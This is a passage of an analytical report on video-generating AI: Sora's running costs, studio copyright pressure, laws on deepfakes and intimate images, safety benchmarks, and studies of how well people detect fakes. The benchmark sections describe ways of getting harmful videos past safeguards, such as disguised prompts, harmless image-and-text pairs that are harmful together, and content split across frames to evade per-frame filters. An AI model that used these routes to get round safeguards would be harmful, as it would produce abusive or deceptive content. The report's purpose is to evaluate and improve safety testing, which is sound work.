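News coverage of Sora put its cost to OpenAI at either $1 million or $15 million a day. The lower figure comes from Jin and Toonkel in the Wall Street Journal, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. They report it as a loss, meaning costs minus revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* and Kotaku repeat it as a cost, but both cite the Journal, so they do not confirm it independently.

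The higher figure comes from an estimate that Forbes published in November 2025. Forbes started from about 4.5 million downloads, assumed that a quarter of those people made ten videos a day, and used an estimated cost of $1.30 for a ten-second clip:

4.5 million × 0.25 × 10 × $1.30 ≈ $14.6 million

The number of videos is the weakest part of this calculation. It requires more than 1.1 million people to each make ten videos a day, but Similarweb's estimate of Sora's entire user base peaked at about a million. In addition, many people who download an app use it only a few times.

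OpenAI's accounts do not show whether Sora 2 cost $15 million a day to run. TechSpot puts OpenAI's total cost of revenue in 2025, which includes the cost of running its models, at $7.5 billion. Sora 2 was available for about three months of that year. At $15 million a day, it would have cost roughly $1.4 billion, or 18% of the total. That is a lot for an app with so few users, but it is possible.

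The $1 million figure is more believable, at least for the months after the initial excitement. At $1.30 a clip, $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips a day, or about one and a half for each of 500,000 daily users. But the figure comes from a single anonymous source, and if Sora brought in any revenue, OpenAI's cost would have been higher than its loss. The $15 million figure is better understood as a rough upper limit for the busiest weeks.

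Sora used processor time that OpenAI expected would earn more if it went to coding tools and assistants. A loss of $1 million a day would not by itself have forced OpenAI to close Sora, since the company's operating loss in 2025 was $20.92 billion, or about $57 million a day.

### Why a video takes more computing than a page of text

A few seconds of video can contain hundreds of thousands of patches, against little more than 1,000 tokens in a 1,000-word text. A diffusion model also processes every patch again at each step. Most of the open video models tested in *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) used about 60 steps. For a clip with 200,000 patches, this gives

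200,000 × 60 = 12 million

patches to process, or about 12,000 times as many pieces as in the text. The real difference in cost may be smaller, because leading text models are often larger than video models and do more work on each piece. A text model may also write many thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

Longer clips quickly become expensive to generate. In many video models, each patch of the video exchanges information with every other patch, so doubling the number of patches quadruples that part of the work. Higher resolution also increases the work. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, largely because its frames had about 2.6 times as many pixels.

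The table converts several published measurements into watt-hours. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for six minutes.

| Output | Energy | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.3 Wh | *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* |
| Clip from AnimateDiff | 0.14 Wh | *Video Killed the Energy Budget* |
| Clip from HunyuanVideo, 129 frames | 322 Wh | *Where Do the Joules Go?* |
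| Clip from Wan 2.1, 14-billion version | 415 Wh | *Video Killed the Energy Budget* |
| Five-second clip from CogVideoX | 944 Wh | *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* |

*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) takes its two figures from MIT Technology Review and puts the CogVideoX clip at about 700 times the energy of a high-quality image. *Where Do the Joules Go?* found a smaller gap, with videos needing roughly ten to a hundred times as much energy as images. Its energy figure for Wan 2.1 was about a fifth of the one in the table. Differences in hardware, resolution and the number of steps can change the results severalfold. AnimateDiff used so little energy partly because it took only four steps.

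Electricity is a small part of the expense. The HunyuanVideo clip used 1.16 million joules, which is 0.32 kilowatt-hours, or about 3 cents' worth at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a processor drawing one kilowatt would have needed 1,160 seconds, a little over 19 minutes, to use that much energy. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, the clip costs

(1,160 / 3,600) × $3 ≈ $0.97

for about five seconds of video. The power draw and rental price here are assumptions, and a company with its own processors and more efficient software would pay less. A service that gives such clips away could still lose money on every user.

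High costs also affect which companies make video models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was trying to avoid image and video generation, which need far more computing power, while it focused on business customers. Anthropic therefore has no video generator to release or withhold, and the reason is a business choice rather than a judgement about risk.

xAI and Google faced similar technical costs, but The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that they continued with video while OpenAI cut it. Cost therefore explains Sora's closure only together with OpenAI's shortage of processors and its plans to use them for other work.

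### ByteDance and the film studios

Film studios can pressure a video developer without suing. In February 2026, users of ByteDance's new video generator, Seedance 2.0, made clips with copyrighted characters and the likenesses of well-known actors. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major American studios, objected. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. In March it reportedly paused a planned worldwide launch while it dealt with the complaints.

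ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), it could make 30 seconds of video at once, up from 15, and accept as many as 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 sound clips as references. These features help film-makers keep a character consistent from shot to shot, but they also give users more ways to supply characters that belong to someone else. ByteDance released the model first in its apps Jimeng and Doubao and said that outside programmers would get access soon, but it gave no reason for that order.

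About three weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported that ByteDance had added safeguards to the Seedance platform. The Motion Picture Association said the company had taken its feedback. TechNode does not describe the safeguards or connect them specifically to version 2.5. But by October version 2.5 was refusing some tasks in the SuperCLUE benchmark, which suggests the service enforced some limits.

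The studios' complaints changed what users could make with Seedance, and apparently when people outside China could use it, but did not stop ByteDance from releasing a more capable model. ByteDance could impose new safeguards on every user only because it hosted the model.

OpenAI had done much the same with Sora 2. Jin and Toonkel describe its original copyright safeguards as fairly loose, and users soon filled the app with famous characters. OpenAI tightened its controls after Hollywood objected. For both companies, copyright was mainly a reason to change a service after launch.

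### Lawsuits over video, images and text

In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California, accusing it of copying their characters and warning about a video service it was preparing. Midjourney launched its first video model a week later. Warner Bros. Discovery also sued Midjourney that September.

The same month, all three studios sued MiniMax over its video generator Hailuo. MiniMax still published the weights of H3 in July 2026. H3's licence reportedly excludes the United States, and the lawsuit may have influenced that, but the licence reportedly excludes several other places too.

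The day before it announced its agreement with OpenAI, Disney also threatened Google with a letter alleging copyright infringement "on a massive scale", Jin and Toonkel report. Google continued to offer video generation and introduced Gemini Omni the following May.

Copyright risk is a weak explanation for why developers treat text and video models differently, because text developers have faced plenty of it too. Authors sued Meta in July 2023 over the books it had used to train LLaMA, and Meta kept publishing the weights of new Llama models during the case. Meta won a ruling in June 2025, after the authors presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Anthropic, whose main products are text models, agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books.

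Courts have also disagreed about whether a model's weights can be an illegal copy. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because they did not store those photographs. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. These were first-instance rulings under different national laws, but they do not support the idea that text models' weights are always legally safer to publish.

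Film studios may still be more intimidating opponents than individual authors. They own characters that a jury can recognise immediately. They also control licences that video companies want, which gives a developer a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them, whatever its chances of winning in court.

### Laws on intimate images and labelling

Laws on sexual images apply to pictures and video far more than to text. The main recent laws differ in whether they restrict the person who makes an image, the website that shows it or the company that supplies the tool.

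| Law | Main requirement | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | No publication of intimate images without consent, including AI fakes; removal within 48 hours of a valid request | People who publish the images; platforms for users' content |
| EU ban on AI nudification tools (December 2026) | Adequate safeguards against non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | Companies that offer AI systems in the EU |
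| UK Data (Use and Access) Act (2025) | No creating, or asking others to create, intimate images of adults without consent | People who make or request the images |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks on generated text, images, sound and video; disclosure of deepfakes | Developers and businesses that use AI |
| China's labelling measures (September 2025) | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content | AI services and the platforms that distribute the content |

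The Take It Down Act gives a developer little reason to keep a video model's weights private. A person who publishes a fake sexual video of a colleague can face prosecution, and since 19 May 2026 a social network has had to remove such a video on request. This removal duty would usually affect a company that only publishes a model less than one that runs a public feed. Sora had such a feed, but OpenAI closed the app in April, before the duty took effect, and did not give the law as a reason.

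The EU ban affects release decisions more directly because it covers the company that supplies the system. A hosted service can try to comply by checking requests and outputs. For a developer that publishes weights, compliance depends largely on whether regulators would accept safeguards that users can remove. By early December 2026, the ban had been in force for only a few days, too short a time to show whether it would lead developers to withdraw open models from Europe. The British government also said in January, during the Grok scandal, that it would outlaw tools designed to make such images.

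Labelling laws cover text as well as video, though some duties are broader for video. The EU requires machine-readable marks on both. A business there generally has to disclose a realistic fake picture, recording or video, but it has to disclose AI-generated text only on matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. China's labelling measures also cover text. Older Chinese rules, in force since January 2023, require services that let users edit a person's face or voice to tell users to get that person's consent.

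Labelling laws give developers another reason to host a model rather than publish its weights, because users who run the weights themselves can leave out the required marks. But this reason applies to image, sound and text models as well as video generators.

The law has most visibly affected where companies offer their models. OpenAI's first launch of Sora and Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo both left out the EU and Britain. Neither company publicly attributed its choice to a particular law.

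### Which decisions cost and law explain

Computing costs are a good explanation for why a developer closes a hosted service, but they don't explain well why it keeps the weights private, since people who download a model pay to run it themselves. OpenAI could have published Sora's weights and still stopped paying to serve its users, but it kept them private. The possible deal with Katzenberg's start-up shows one commercial reason for doing so, which is that a private model has value to a buyer.

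Cost is an even weaker explanation for some of the speech and face models that companies held back. VASA-1 could run on a gaming graphics card, and OpenAI was already using Voice Engine in ChatGPT when it restricted voice copying and gave up possible sales. Copyright also explains these decisions poorly, since the main danger was that someone would impersonate a real person.

Companies may restrict voice-cloning tools because they fear lawsuits, and here the sceptics' distinction between safety and business becomes less clear. A bank customer who loses money to a copied voice may sue the company that supplied the tool. A company that restricts the tool to avoid being sued is responding to the same harm as one that restricts it out of concern for the customer. The company's motive matters less to the customer than whether the law makes it pay for the harm it helps to cause.

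Concern for safety and fear of lawsuits are easier to tell apart when the people at risk have little power to sue. Alibaba published Wan 2.2 despite reports that people had abused Wan 2.1, while ByteDance and OpenAI tightened their rules after complaints from film studios, estates and actors. This difference supports the view that legal exposure matters more than safety, although the companies also worked in different countries and released their models in different ways.

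Sora 2's original rules are harder for the sceptics to explain. When OpenAI launched the app, it strictly limited the use of real people's likenesses but set much looser limits on copyrighted characters. A company concerned only with lawsuits would probably have protected the characters first, because the studios that owned them could afford to sue and had recently sued AI companies. OpenAI instead gave stronger protection to private individuals, most of whom could not have afforded to sue it.

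## Whether less is known about the dangers of video than about those of text and images

Not knowing a model's dangers can be a good reason to delay its release, but it justifies treating video more strictly than text only if less is known about video. Judging by published safety tests, this was true in 2023. Researchers have since built several large tests for video generators, and the remaining differences are mostly in how current and accurate the tests are.

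### The count of safety tests in 2023

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that less is understood about the dangers of video than about those of text and images. The team, at Google DeepMind, gathered every safety evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. They counted both sets of inputs with a way of scoring the results and methods such as red-teaming, but only if someone had published results from using them on a generative model. Of these evaluations, 75% tested text output, four tested audio, and none tested video.

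That count relied on what one group of people already knew, so several of them repeated it with a systematic search. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases and the websites of policy organisations, read developers' system cards, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They looked for work in English from January 2018 to 15 December 2023 and found more than 200 evaluations. Still, only four tested audio and none tested video.

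The search probably favoured text and images somewhat. Its list of model names included the image generators DALL-E and Imagen but no video generators, such as Meta's Make-A-Video. The team also searched for general terms for each risk, so it could still have found a test of a video generator.

Some testing of video models had taken place despite the count of zero. Google, for example, had tried out filters on Imagen Video in 2022, but outsiders had no published test they could run themselves. Even the many tests of text models left gaps in what people understood. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 60 of which covered only text, but they noted that many types of discrimination, including by religion and disability, had little or no coverage.

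The recount by Rauh and colleagues was already out of date when they published it in October 2024, because a large safety test for video generators had been released three months earlier. In early 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* still described audio, images and video as "largely unexamined", but it relied on earlier reviews.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, did not settle how much the balance had changed, because it did not divide its main results by modality. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Scored from 0 to 3 for detail, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The outside sources had an advantage because the team had searched for papers that contained evaluations. Even so, the low score for developers suggests that the public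 learns about most of these risks from outsiders, who need access to a model before they can test it.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 earlier safety benchmarks for image and video generators. A benchmark is a fixed set of test requests with a method for scoring the results. Six of the 11 tested only video, four tested only images and one tested both. The list is a selection and leaves out text models, so it only partly updates the 2023 count. But it shows that researchers now have several safety tests for video, and that video is not obviously behind still images.

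Benchmarks that cover several modalities still focus mostly on text. The first full version of a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, described in *AILuminate* (2025), tested only text, apart from a pilot set of 774 prompts for image generators. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a Korean safety benchmark with 11,480 items, of which 83% are for text, 10% for images and less than 4% for video.

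### An early benchmark for video generators

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *T2VSafetyBench*, assembled 4,400 prompts covering 12 kinds of risk, including pornography, violence, misuse of public figures, false information and copyright infringement. They took 2,325 prompts from a collection of real users' requests, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 1,230, and produced the other 845 with known methods for getting past safeguards. They gave the prompts to four video generators and made four videos for each prompt.

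GPT-4 then judged each clip by looking at one frame per second, with all the frames shown together. Sixty volunteers also watched the full videos, and at least three people rated each one. The table gives the volunteers' results. The last column is for temporal risk, meaning harm that appears only in the sequence of frames.

| Model | Filters | Unsafe videos, average of all 12 risks | Unsafe videos, temporal risk |
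|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | Prompts | 59.0% | 90.6% |
| Gen-2 | Finished videos | 40.9% | 4.3% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Prompts and finished videos | 46.8% | 3.5% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | None | 52.1% | 3.2% |

Filters on finished videos worked well against some material. People rated less than 1% of Gen-2's videos pornographic, compared with about 50% for Open-Sora. But none of the four developers had specific checks for false information, and all four models did badly in that category.

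A low temporal-risk rate can mean that a video model has good safeguards or that it isn't very capable. Open-Sora had no filters and still had the lowest rate of the four models, because it usually couldn't produce the changes that the prompts described. Pika was better at complex movement and changing text, so it could follow the harmful prompts. Miao and colleagues concluded that risks would grow as models improved unless developers dealt with them directly. A reassuring test of one video model is therefore weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

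### Harm that no single frame shows

One example in T2VSafetyBench is a billboard that shows the first two letters of a swear word and then the last two. Neither half is offensive on its own. The example is trivial, but it shows why a filter that checks every frame of a video can still miss what a viewer would notice.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, describe the usual per-frame check with a formula. Let *S*(*v*) be 1 if a frame *v* contains forbidden material and 0 if it does not. A video with *n* frames then has the score

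*R* = max[*S*(*v*₁), *S*(*v*₂), …, *S*(*v*ₙ)]

A video gets the score of its worst frame, so one frame of graphic violence gives the whole video a score of 1. In the billboard video, the frames with the first two letters and the frames with the last two letters all score 0, so the video passes. Checking more frames does not help, because each one is harmless on its own.

To catch the word, the check has to score sequences. Zou and colleagues write this as a second formula, which takes the highest score over every unbroken run of frames, from any starting frame to any later one. A video with *n* frames has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 such runs, including single frames. The five-second clips from Kandinsky 6.0 Video have 121 frames, so each contains

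121 × 122 / 2 = 7,381

runs. A developer does not have to check them all, and could instead have a model watch the whole clip or a series of overlapping sections. But that model must understand order and movement, which is harder than recognising a forbidden picture.

Rapid flashing is a more serious example, because it can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. The danger comes from how quickly the light changes, so a single frame may show nothing except a bright or dark room.

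Zou and colleagues also discuss a different problem, in which a harmless prompt leads to a harmful ending. If someone asks for two men having a heated argument in a car park, the model may continue the story until one attacks the other. A filter that reads only the prompt would probably allow it, but a per-frame check of the finished video could catch it because the attack would be visible in individual frames.

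Temporal risk is specific to video, but it probably accounts for only a small part of the harm that video generators cause. A fake sexual video of a real person, for example, usually contains many plainly sexual frames, which a per-frame filter can recognise. Temporal risk is a good reason to improve video filters, but weaker evidence that the most serious dangers of video are still unknown.

### A closed model that did worse than the open ones

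*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) is a broader set of tests for video models. Its safety section has 780 prompts in 13 categories, including temporal risk and physical harm such as flashing. Some prompts ask for harmful material directly, and others disguise the request in harmless-looking language. The researchers tested seven video generators, took ten frames from each clip and used GPT-4o to judge whether the result was harmful. Its judgments matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

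| Model | Weights | Requests refused | Harmful videos, direct requests | Harmful videos, disguised requests | Harmful videos, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | Open | 0% | 34% | 14% | 24% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | Open | 0% | 46% | 21% | 33% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | Open | 0% | 46% | 19% | 33% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Open | 0% | 45% | 26% | 36% |
| Pika | Closed | 3% | 52% | 28% | 40% |
| Luma | Closed | 25% | 19% | 14% | 17% |
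| Nova Reel | Closed | 63% | 8% | 11% | 10% |

The four open models refused none of the requests and produced harmful videos at rates of 24% to 36%. The rate for Pika, a closed model, was 40%. Pika's developer could have refused these requests but almost never did. Keeping the weights private makes safeguards possible but doesn't ensure that a service is safe, as xAI's handling of Grok also showed.

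Refusals seem to explain much of Nova Reel's good result. If the harm rates count refused requests as harmless, as the figures suggest, then about 27% of the requests that Nova Reel accepted led to harmful videos (10% divided by 37%). That is slightly more than the 24% for VideoCrafter2, which accepted every request. The comparison is rough, because the requests that Nova Reel accepted may have differed in kind from those it refused. Two of the researchers worked at Amazon, which makes Nova Reel.

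Disguising a request made most of the models less likely to produce harmful content. Potter and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability, since they often failed to understand what the prompt was asking for. Miao and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier. If limited ability is the reason, a more capable model might produce harmful content more often when given these prompts.

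The test was also better at finding some harms than others. Potter and colleagues included flashing among the risks, but their method was poorly suited to measuring it. Ten frames from a clip of up to ten seconds is about one frame per second, which is too few to show how fast a light is flashing.

Besides safety, the team tested bias with 1,086 prompts. They found that video models over-represented white people and younger people, and that most also over-represented men when given prompts about social stereotypes. Overall, the over-representation was greater than in image models. When Google Research withheld the image generator Imagen in 2022, it cited the lack of established measures of bias. Researchers can now measure this problem in video, though developers have not solved it.

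### A harmless photograph and a harmless instruction

Most early video benchmarks tested only written prompts, but many people start with a photograph. A user might upload a picture of two rival presidential candidates and write "make these two people hug". The picture and the instruction are harmless on their own, but together they could produce a realistic video of an event that never happened, which someone could use to mislead voters.

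A filter that checks the picture and the text separately may approve both even if they are harmful together. To catch this, it has to check who is in the picture, what the instruction would make them do and how viewers might understand the result. The first two are difficult to check automatically, and the third often depends on a caption that the user has not written yet.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-Bench*, tested this kind of request with 392 pairs of an image and a written prompt, divided among ten categories of harm. They collected images from sources including YouTube and a public research database, used GPT-4o to write the prompts, and checked the pairs by hand. GPT-4o gave each video an unsafety score, and a separate automated measure assessed how well the video followed the prompt. The scores in the table are averages across the ten categories.

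| Model | Weights | Unsafety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 Turbo | Closed | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| Kling 1.0 | Closed | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| I2VGen-XL | Open | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | Open | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| CogVideoX | Open | 44.5 | 66.8 |

Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest unsafety score but also the lowest quality score, so it may have appeared safe partly because it failed to follow instructions. Kling, by contrast, followed prompts better than I2VGen-XL and still scored as safer, which suggests that its better safety score was partly due to its safeguards.

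Ma and colleagues also tested two separate filters, one for text and one for images. The filters failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories. They did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the written prompt often revealed the user's intention. This is useful for judging the risk of intimate imagery, because a request to undress someone usually makes the intention clear.

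The results are weak evidence about the video models people were using when the benchmark came out in June 2026, because Gen-3 Turbo, Kling 1.0 and CogVideoX all date from 2024. By then, OpenAI had released and closed Sora 2, and ByteDance had released Seedance 2.0. Ma and colleagues established a way to test combinations of pictures and text, but a developer cannot use their scores to judge how dangerous a new model is.

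Two months later, Jiang and colleagues tested much newer models on a much larger scale. They wrote 11,024 requests that combined text, images, sound and video in every possible way, and had experts judge the results. In 1,450 of the requests, each part was harmless on its own. Seedance 2.0, a closed model with commercial safeguards, produced the intended harmful content in 34% of tests. The rates for three open models, including MiniMax H3, ranged from 73% to 92%.

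These rates measure how models respond to people trying to misuse them, not what share of ordinary videos is harmful. The higher rates also don't prove that models became more dangerous after 2025, because Potter and colleagues used different prompts. Comparing Seedance with the open models is more informative. Seedance, a closed service, was much safer, whereas Pika, also closed, had been worse than its open rivals. Together, these results suggest that the quality of a service's safeguards matters more than whether it is closed.

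### Why tests of video fell behind

Rauh and colleagues thought researchers tested language models first partly because those models spread quickly and had many users. They did not think researchers had compared the dangers and concluded that text was worse.

Developers probably added to the delay by withholding video models. Outsiders could not test Make-A-Video or Imagen Video in 2022 because Meta and Google had not released them. Miao and colleagues built their benchmark in 2024, when OpenAI had announced Sora but not opened it to the public, so they tested Open-Sora instead.

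Video is also more expensive to test. Miao and colleagues generated four videos for each of 4,400 prompts, or 17,600 per model. At the prices that hosted services charged in August 2026, from about $0.05 to $0.75 per second, the same number of five-second clips would cost between

17,600 × 5 × $0.05 = $4,400

and

17,600 × 5 × $0.75 = $66,000

for each model. A test with 780 prompts and one clip for each would cost between about $200 and $2,900. These sums are manageable for a large company but could discourage a university group from testing many models or repeating its tests.

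Judging the videos can take more effort than making them. Three experts each rated all 32,592 videos in the study by Jiang and colleagues. At an assumed 30 seconds per rating, the 97,776 ratings would take about 815 hours. The team had first tried three automated judges, which sometimes missed harm that came from the picture and sound together. All three automated judges agreed on only 62% of the videos, while all three experts agreed on 96%.

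Researchers with fewer resources take shortcuts. Lim and colleagues judged each clip from Google's Veo 2 by a single frame, which a program chose for its sharpness and information content. They acknowledged that this could not reveal risks that depend on movement or changes of scene. They also ran each video prompt only once, whereas they had tried blocked image prompts up to three times. They said this was because Google allowed only ten generations a minute. Running all 430 video prompts at that rate would take 43 minutes, so the limit does not fully explain why they did not repeat the run.

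The law makes it especially hard to test for one of the gravest risks, that a model will generate sexual images of children. In many countries, making or possessing such images is a crime even if AI produced them. A researcher who asks a model for them may break the law if the model produces them, and good intentions may not be a defence. None of the 12 categories in T2VSafetyBench or the 10 in SafeGen-Bench is specifically about this material.

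Researchers can still test related abilities, such as whether a model makes sexual videos of adults and, separately, whether a filter recognises a child in a lawful picture, as OpenAI did for Sora. If the model makes such videos and the filter often fails to recognise children, the developer has good reason to worry. But these tests do not directly measure how often the complete system would produce abuse material.

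Such laws generally apply more clearly to pictures and video than to written stories, so they restrict tests of text models less. They cannot explain a difference between video and still images, because they affect both in the same way. Tests involving intimate images of adults are easier to carry out lawfully, since researchers can use pictures of adult volunteers.

### Whether ignorance still separates video from text

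Researchers now know much more about what video generators will produce than they did in 2023. They have tested thousands of prompts on open and closed models and repeatedly found that weakly protected models make sexual, violent and misleading videos. A developer releasing a video model in late 2026 can no longer plausibly claim not to know what kinds of abuse to expect.

Judging a video is still harder than reading a text model's answer, because the judge has to follow movement, sound and the relationship between them. Jiang and colleagues found low agreement among their automated judges, which raises doubts about benchmarks that rely on a single judge. In T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4's ratings were usually close to people's, but GPT-4 rated 73% of Pika's videos in the "disturbing content" category as unsafe, while the volunteers rated 98% as unsafe. Developers that rely on automated tests may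 therefore underestimate some risks of video.

Old results are also a bigger problem when better models can follow harmful prompts that earlier ones could not. But long delays are avoidable. MiniMax released H3 on 31 July 2026, and Jiang and colleagues published results for it in August. A company could pay for similar tests before release, or give researchers early access, instead of waiting several years for published research.

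The most important unanswered questions are about what happens after someone makes a video, such as how many people believe it and how it affects the person shown. Benchmarks don't measure these effects. This gap is a poor reason to treat video differently, though, because Weidinger and colleagues found few studies of how any kind of model, including text models, affects people and society.

Uncertainty about the dangers of video therefore gives a developer a reason to test a video model for longer than a comparable text model, but it no longer justifies withholding all video models indefinitely. The case for longer testing is stronger when a model has a new ability, such as producing sound, than when it is another model that turns text into silent clips. Jiang and colleagues did not list sound among the inputs or outputs covered by any of the 11 earlier benchmarks, although several companies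 had already released video generators that produced speech.

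## Whether realistic video does more harm than text or still images

Benchmarks measure how often a model produces harmful material, but not how much damage the material does. If realistic video does more damage than text or still images, developers have a reason to release video models more cautiously. Whether it does depends on the kind of harm. In experiments, video has changed political opinions only slightly more than text has. But it makes sexual abuse material worse, and it threatens people's trust in real recordings.

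### Political belief and persuasion

A person can believe that an event happened without changing their opinions. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) measured both belief and opinion change in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They gave 7,609 Americans messages drawn from 72 political clips. For each message, they randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or see neither.

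In a study by David Rand and other researchers, people who watched a video of an event were more likely to believe it had happened than people who read about it, but video was only slightly better than text at changing attitudes and intentions. Rand said in MIT News that "watching video is not much more persuasive than reading text".

These clips were not deepfakes, but a flawless deepfake would look like a genuine recording, so the study is a fair guide to how the effects of a fake video would differ from those of a written version. The video would probably convince more people that the event took place, which is the purpose of many fakes, but it would not change their politics much more than the text would.

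For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, then tested them in a survey of 5,724 people in autumn 2020. Some people saw a fake video of a politician in an invented scandal, and others got an equivalent story as a text headline or an audio recording. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video convinced over 40% of people, but text and audio were just as convincing. The video also damaged people's opinion of the politician about as much as other fake news did.

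Some studies have found that video misleads people more. In one earlier experiment, people found false news stories more credible as videos than as text or audio, but the researchers used only three stories, so the result may not apply to others. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) cites a study in which people were more vulnerable to video deepfakes than to audio deepfakes or crude edits, and more likely to share them.

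A fake video can hurt a politician even when viewers doubt it. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) describes an experiment with 802 people that compared a deepfake, a crudely edited clip and a video shown in a false context, all conveying the same false message. People rated the deepfake and the crude edit low in credibility, yet both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also lowered their opinion of the politician. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports similar damage in a 2021 experiment on more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, even among viewers who realised the video was fake.

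Neither experiment compared video with text, so neither shows that a written lie would have done less damage. The crude edit misled people even though it was made without a generative model, which suggests that the risk added by a new video generator is smaller than the total harm from fake videos.

### Recognising a fake

In five experiments with 2,215 people, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) found that fake videos were easier to spot than fake transcripts (*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*). This is evidence against the view that video is an especially deceptive medium.

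In one experiment, 501 people judged whether 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, presented in different formats, were real or fake. They were told that half were fake. Participants judged 57% of transcripts correctly, compared with 64% of silent videos without subtitles, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound. Readers of a transcript have only the words to judge by, while viewers of a video can also spot a fake from the voice, mouth or facial expression.

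This advantage lasts only as long as fakes have visible or audible faults. In another of the experiments, which used improved deepfakes, participants caught 83% of those voiced by an actor but only 72% of those with a computer-generated copy of the president's voice. They were also looking for fakes, unlike most people scrolling through a social media feed.

Current video generators leave fewer clues that a clip is fake. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent models to make 2,420 clips of a single person speaking, and matched them to 271 real ones. People who watched the clips without sound caught 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other collections, which consist largely of face swaps and talking heads.

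Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, studied fake footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They used nine generators to continue real videos from their first frame. Reviewers caught 68.6% of the fakes from open models but only 52.9% of those from closed ones. All five reviewers mistook 633 of the fakes for real footage.

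The share of fakes that people catch can be misleading, because someone who calls every video fake will catch them all. A better measure is balanced accuracy, which also counts the real clips that people recognise:

(fakes caught + real clips recognised) / 2

Someone who guesses at random, or always gives the same answer, scores about 50%. The table applies this formula to the published results, including those of *Synthetic Realities* (2026), which studied 87 people and used Google's Veo 3 to make its text-to-video clips.

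| Study | Fake videos | Fakes caught | Real clips recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Original presidential deepfakes | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Groh and colleagues | Improved deepfakes with computer-generated voices | 72% | 86% | 79% |
| Liang and colleagues | Open models | 68.6% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven recent models, no sound | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |
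| Liang and colleagues | Closed models | 52.9% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | Seedance 2.0 only | 40.7% | 71.9% | 56.3% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Text-to-video clips | 43% | 64% | 53.5% |

Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, but their viewers called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they could still tell real clips from fake ones to some extent. Their balanced accuracy is about the same as the 64% that Groh and colleagues found for silent video, which suggests that the missing sound explains part of the low score. It can't explain why the score was lower than for the other two collections if people watched those without sound too.

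When video comes from the best closed generators, people can probably now tell real from fake only about as accurately as they could with transcripts in the earlier experiments. The comparison is rough because those transcripts were of speeches by two very familiar politicians, while the newer videos often show strangers or distant events.

Detection software cannot reliably replace human judgement. Several detectors that did well on older fakes performed close to chance on the clips that Shykula and colleagues collected. When Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a video as people share it online, the proportion of fakes caught by five specially trained detector configurations fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

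Familiarity with deepfakes may not help people spot them. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), 58.7% of participants mistook synthetic videos for real ones. Those who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes answered correctly 41% of the time, compared with 42% for those with no familiarity. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used clips from generators including Sora 2 and Veo 3, found that people who overestimated their ability to spot AI videos were more inclined to share them, though this correlation doesn't prove that overconfidence causes sharing.

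### Persuasion with current generators

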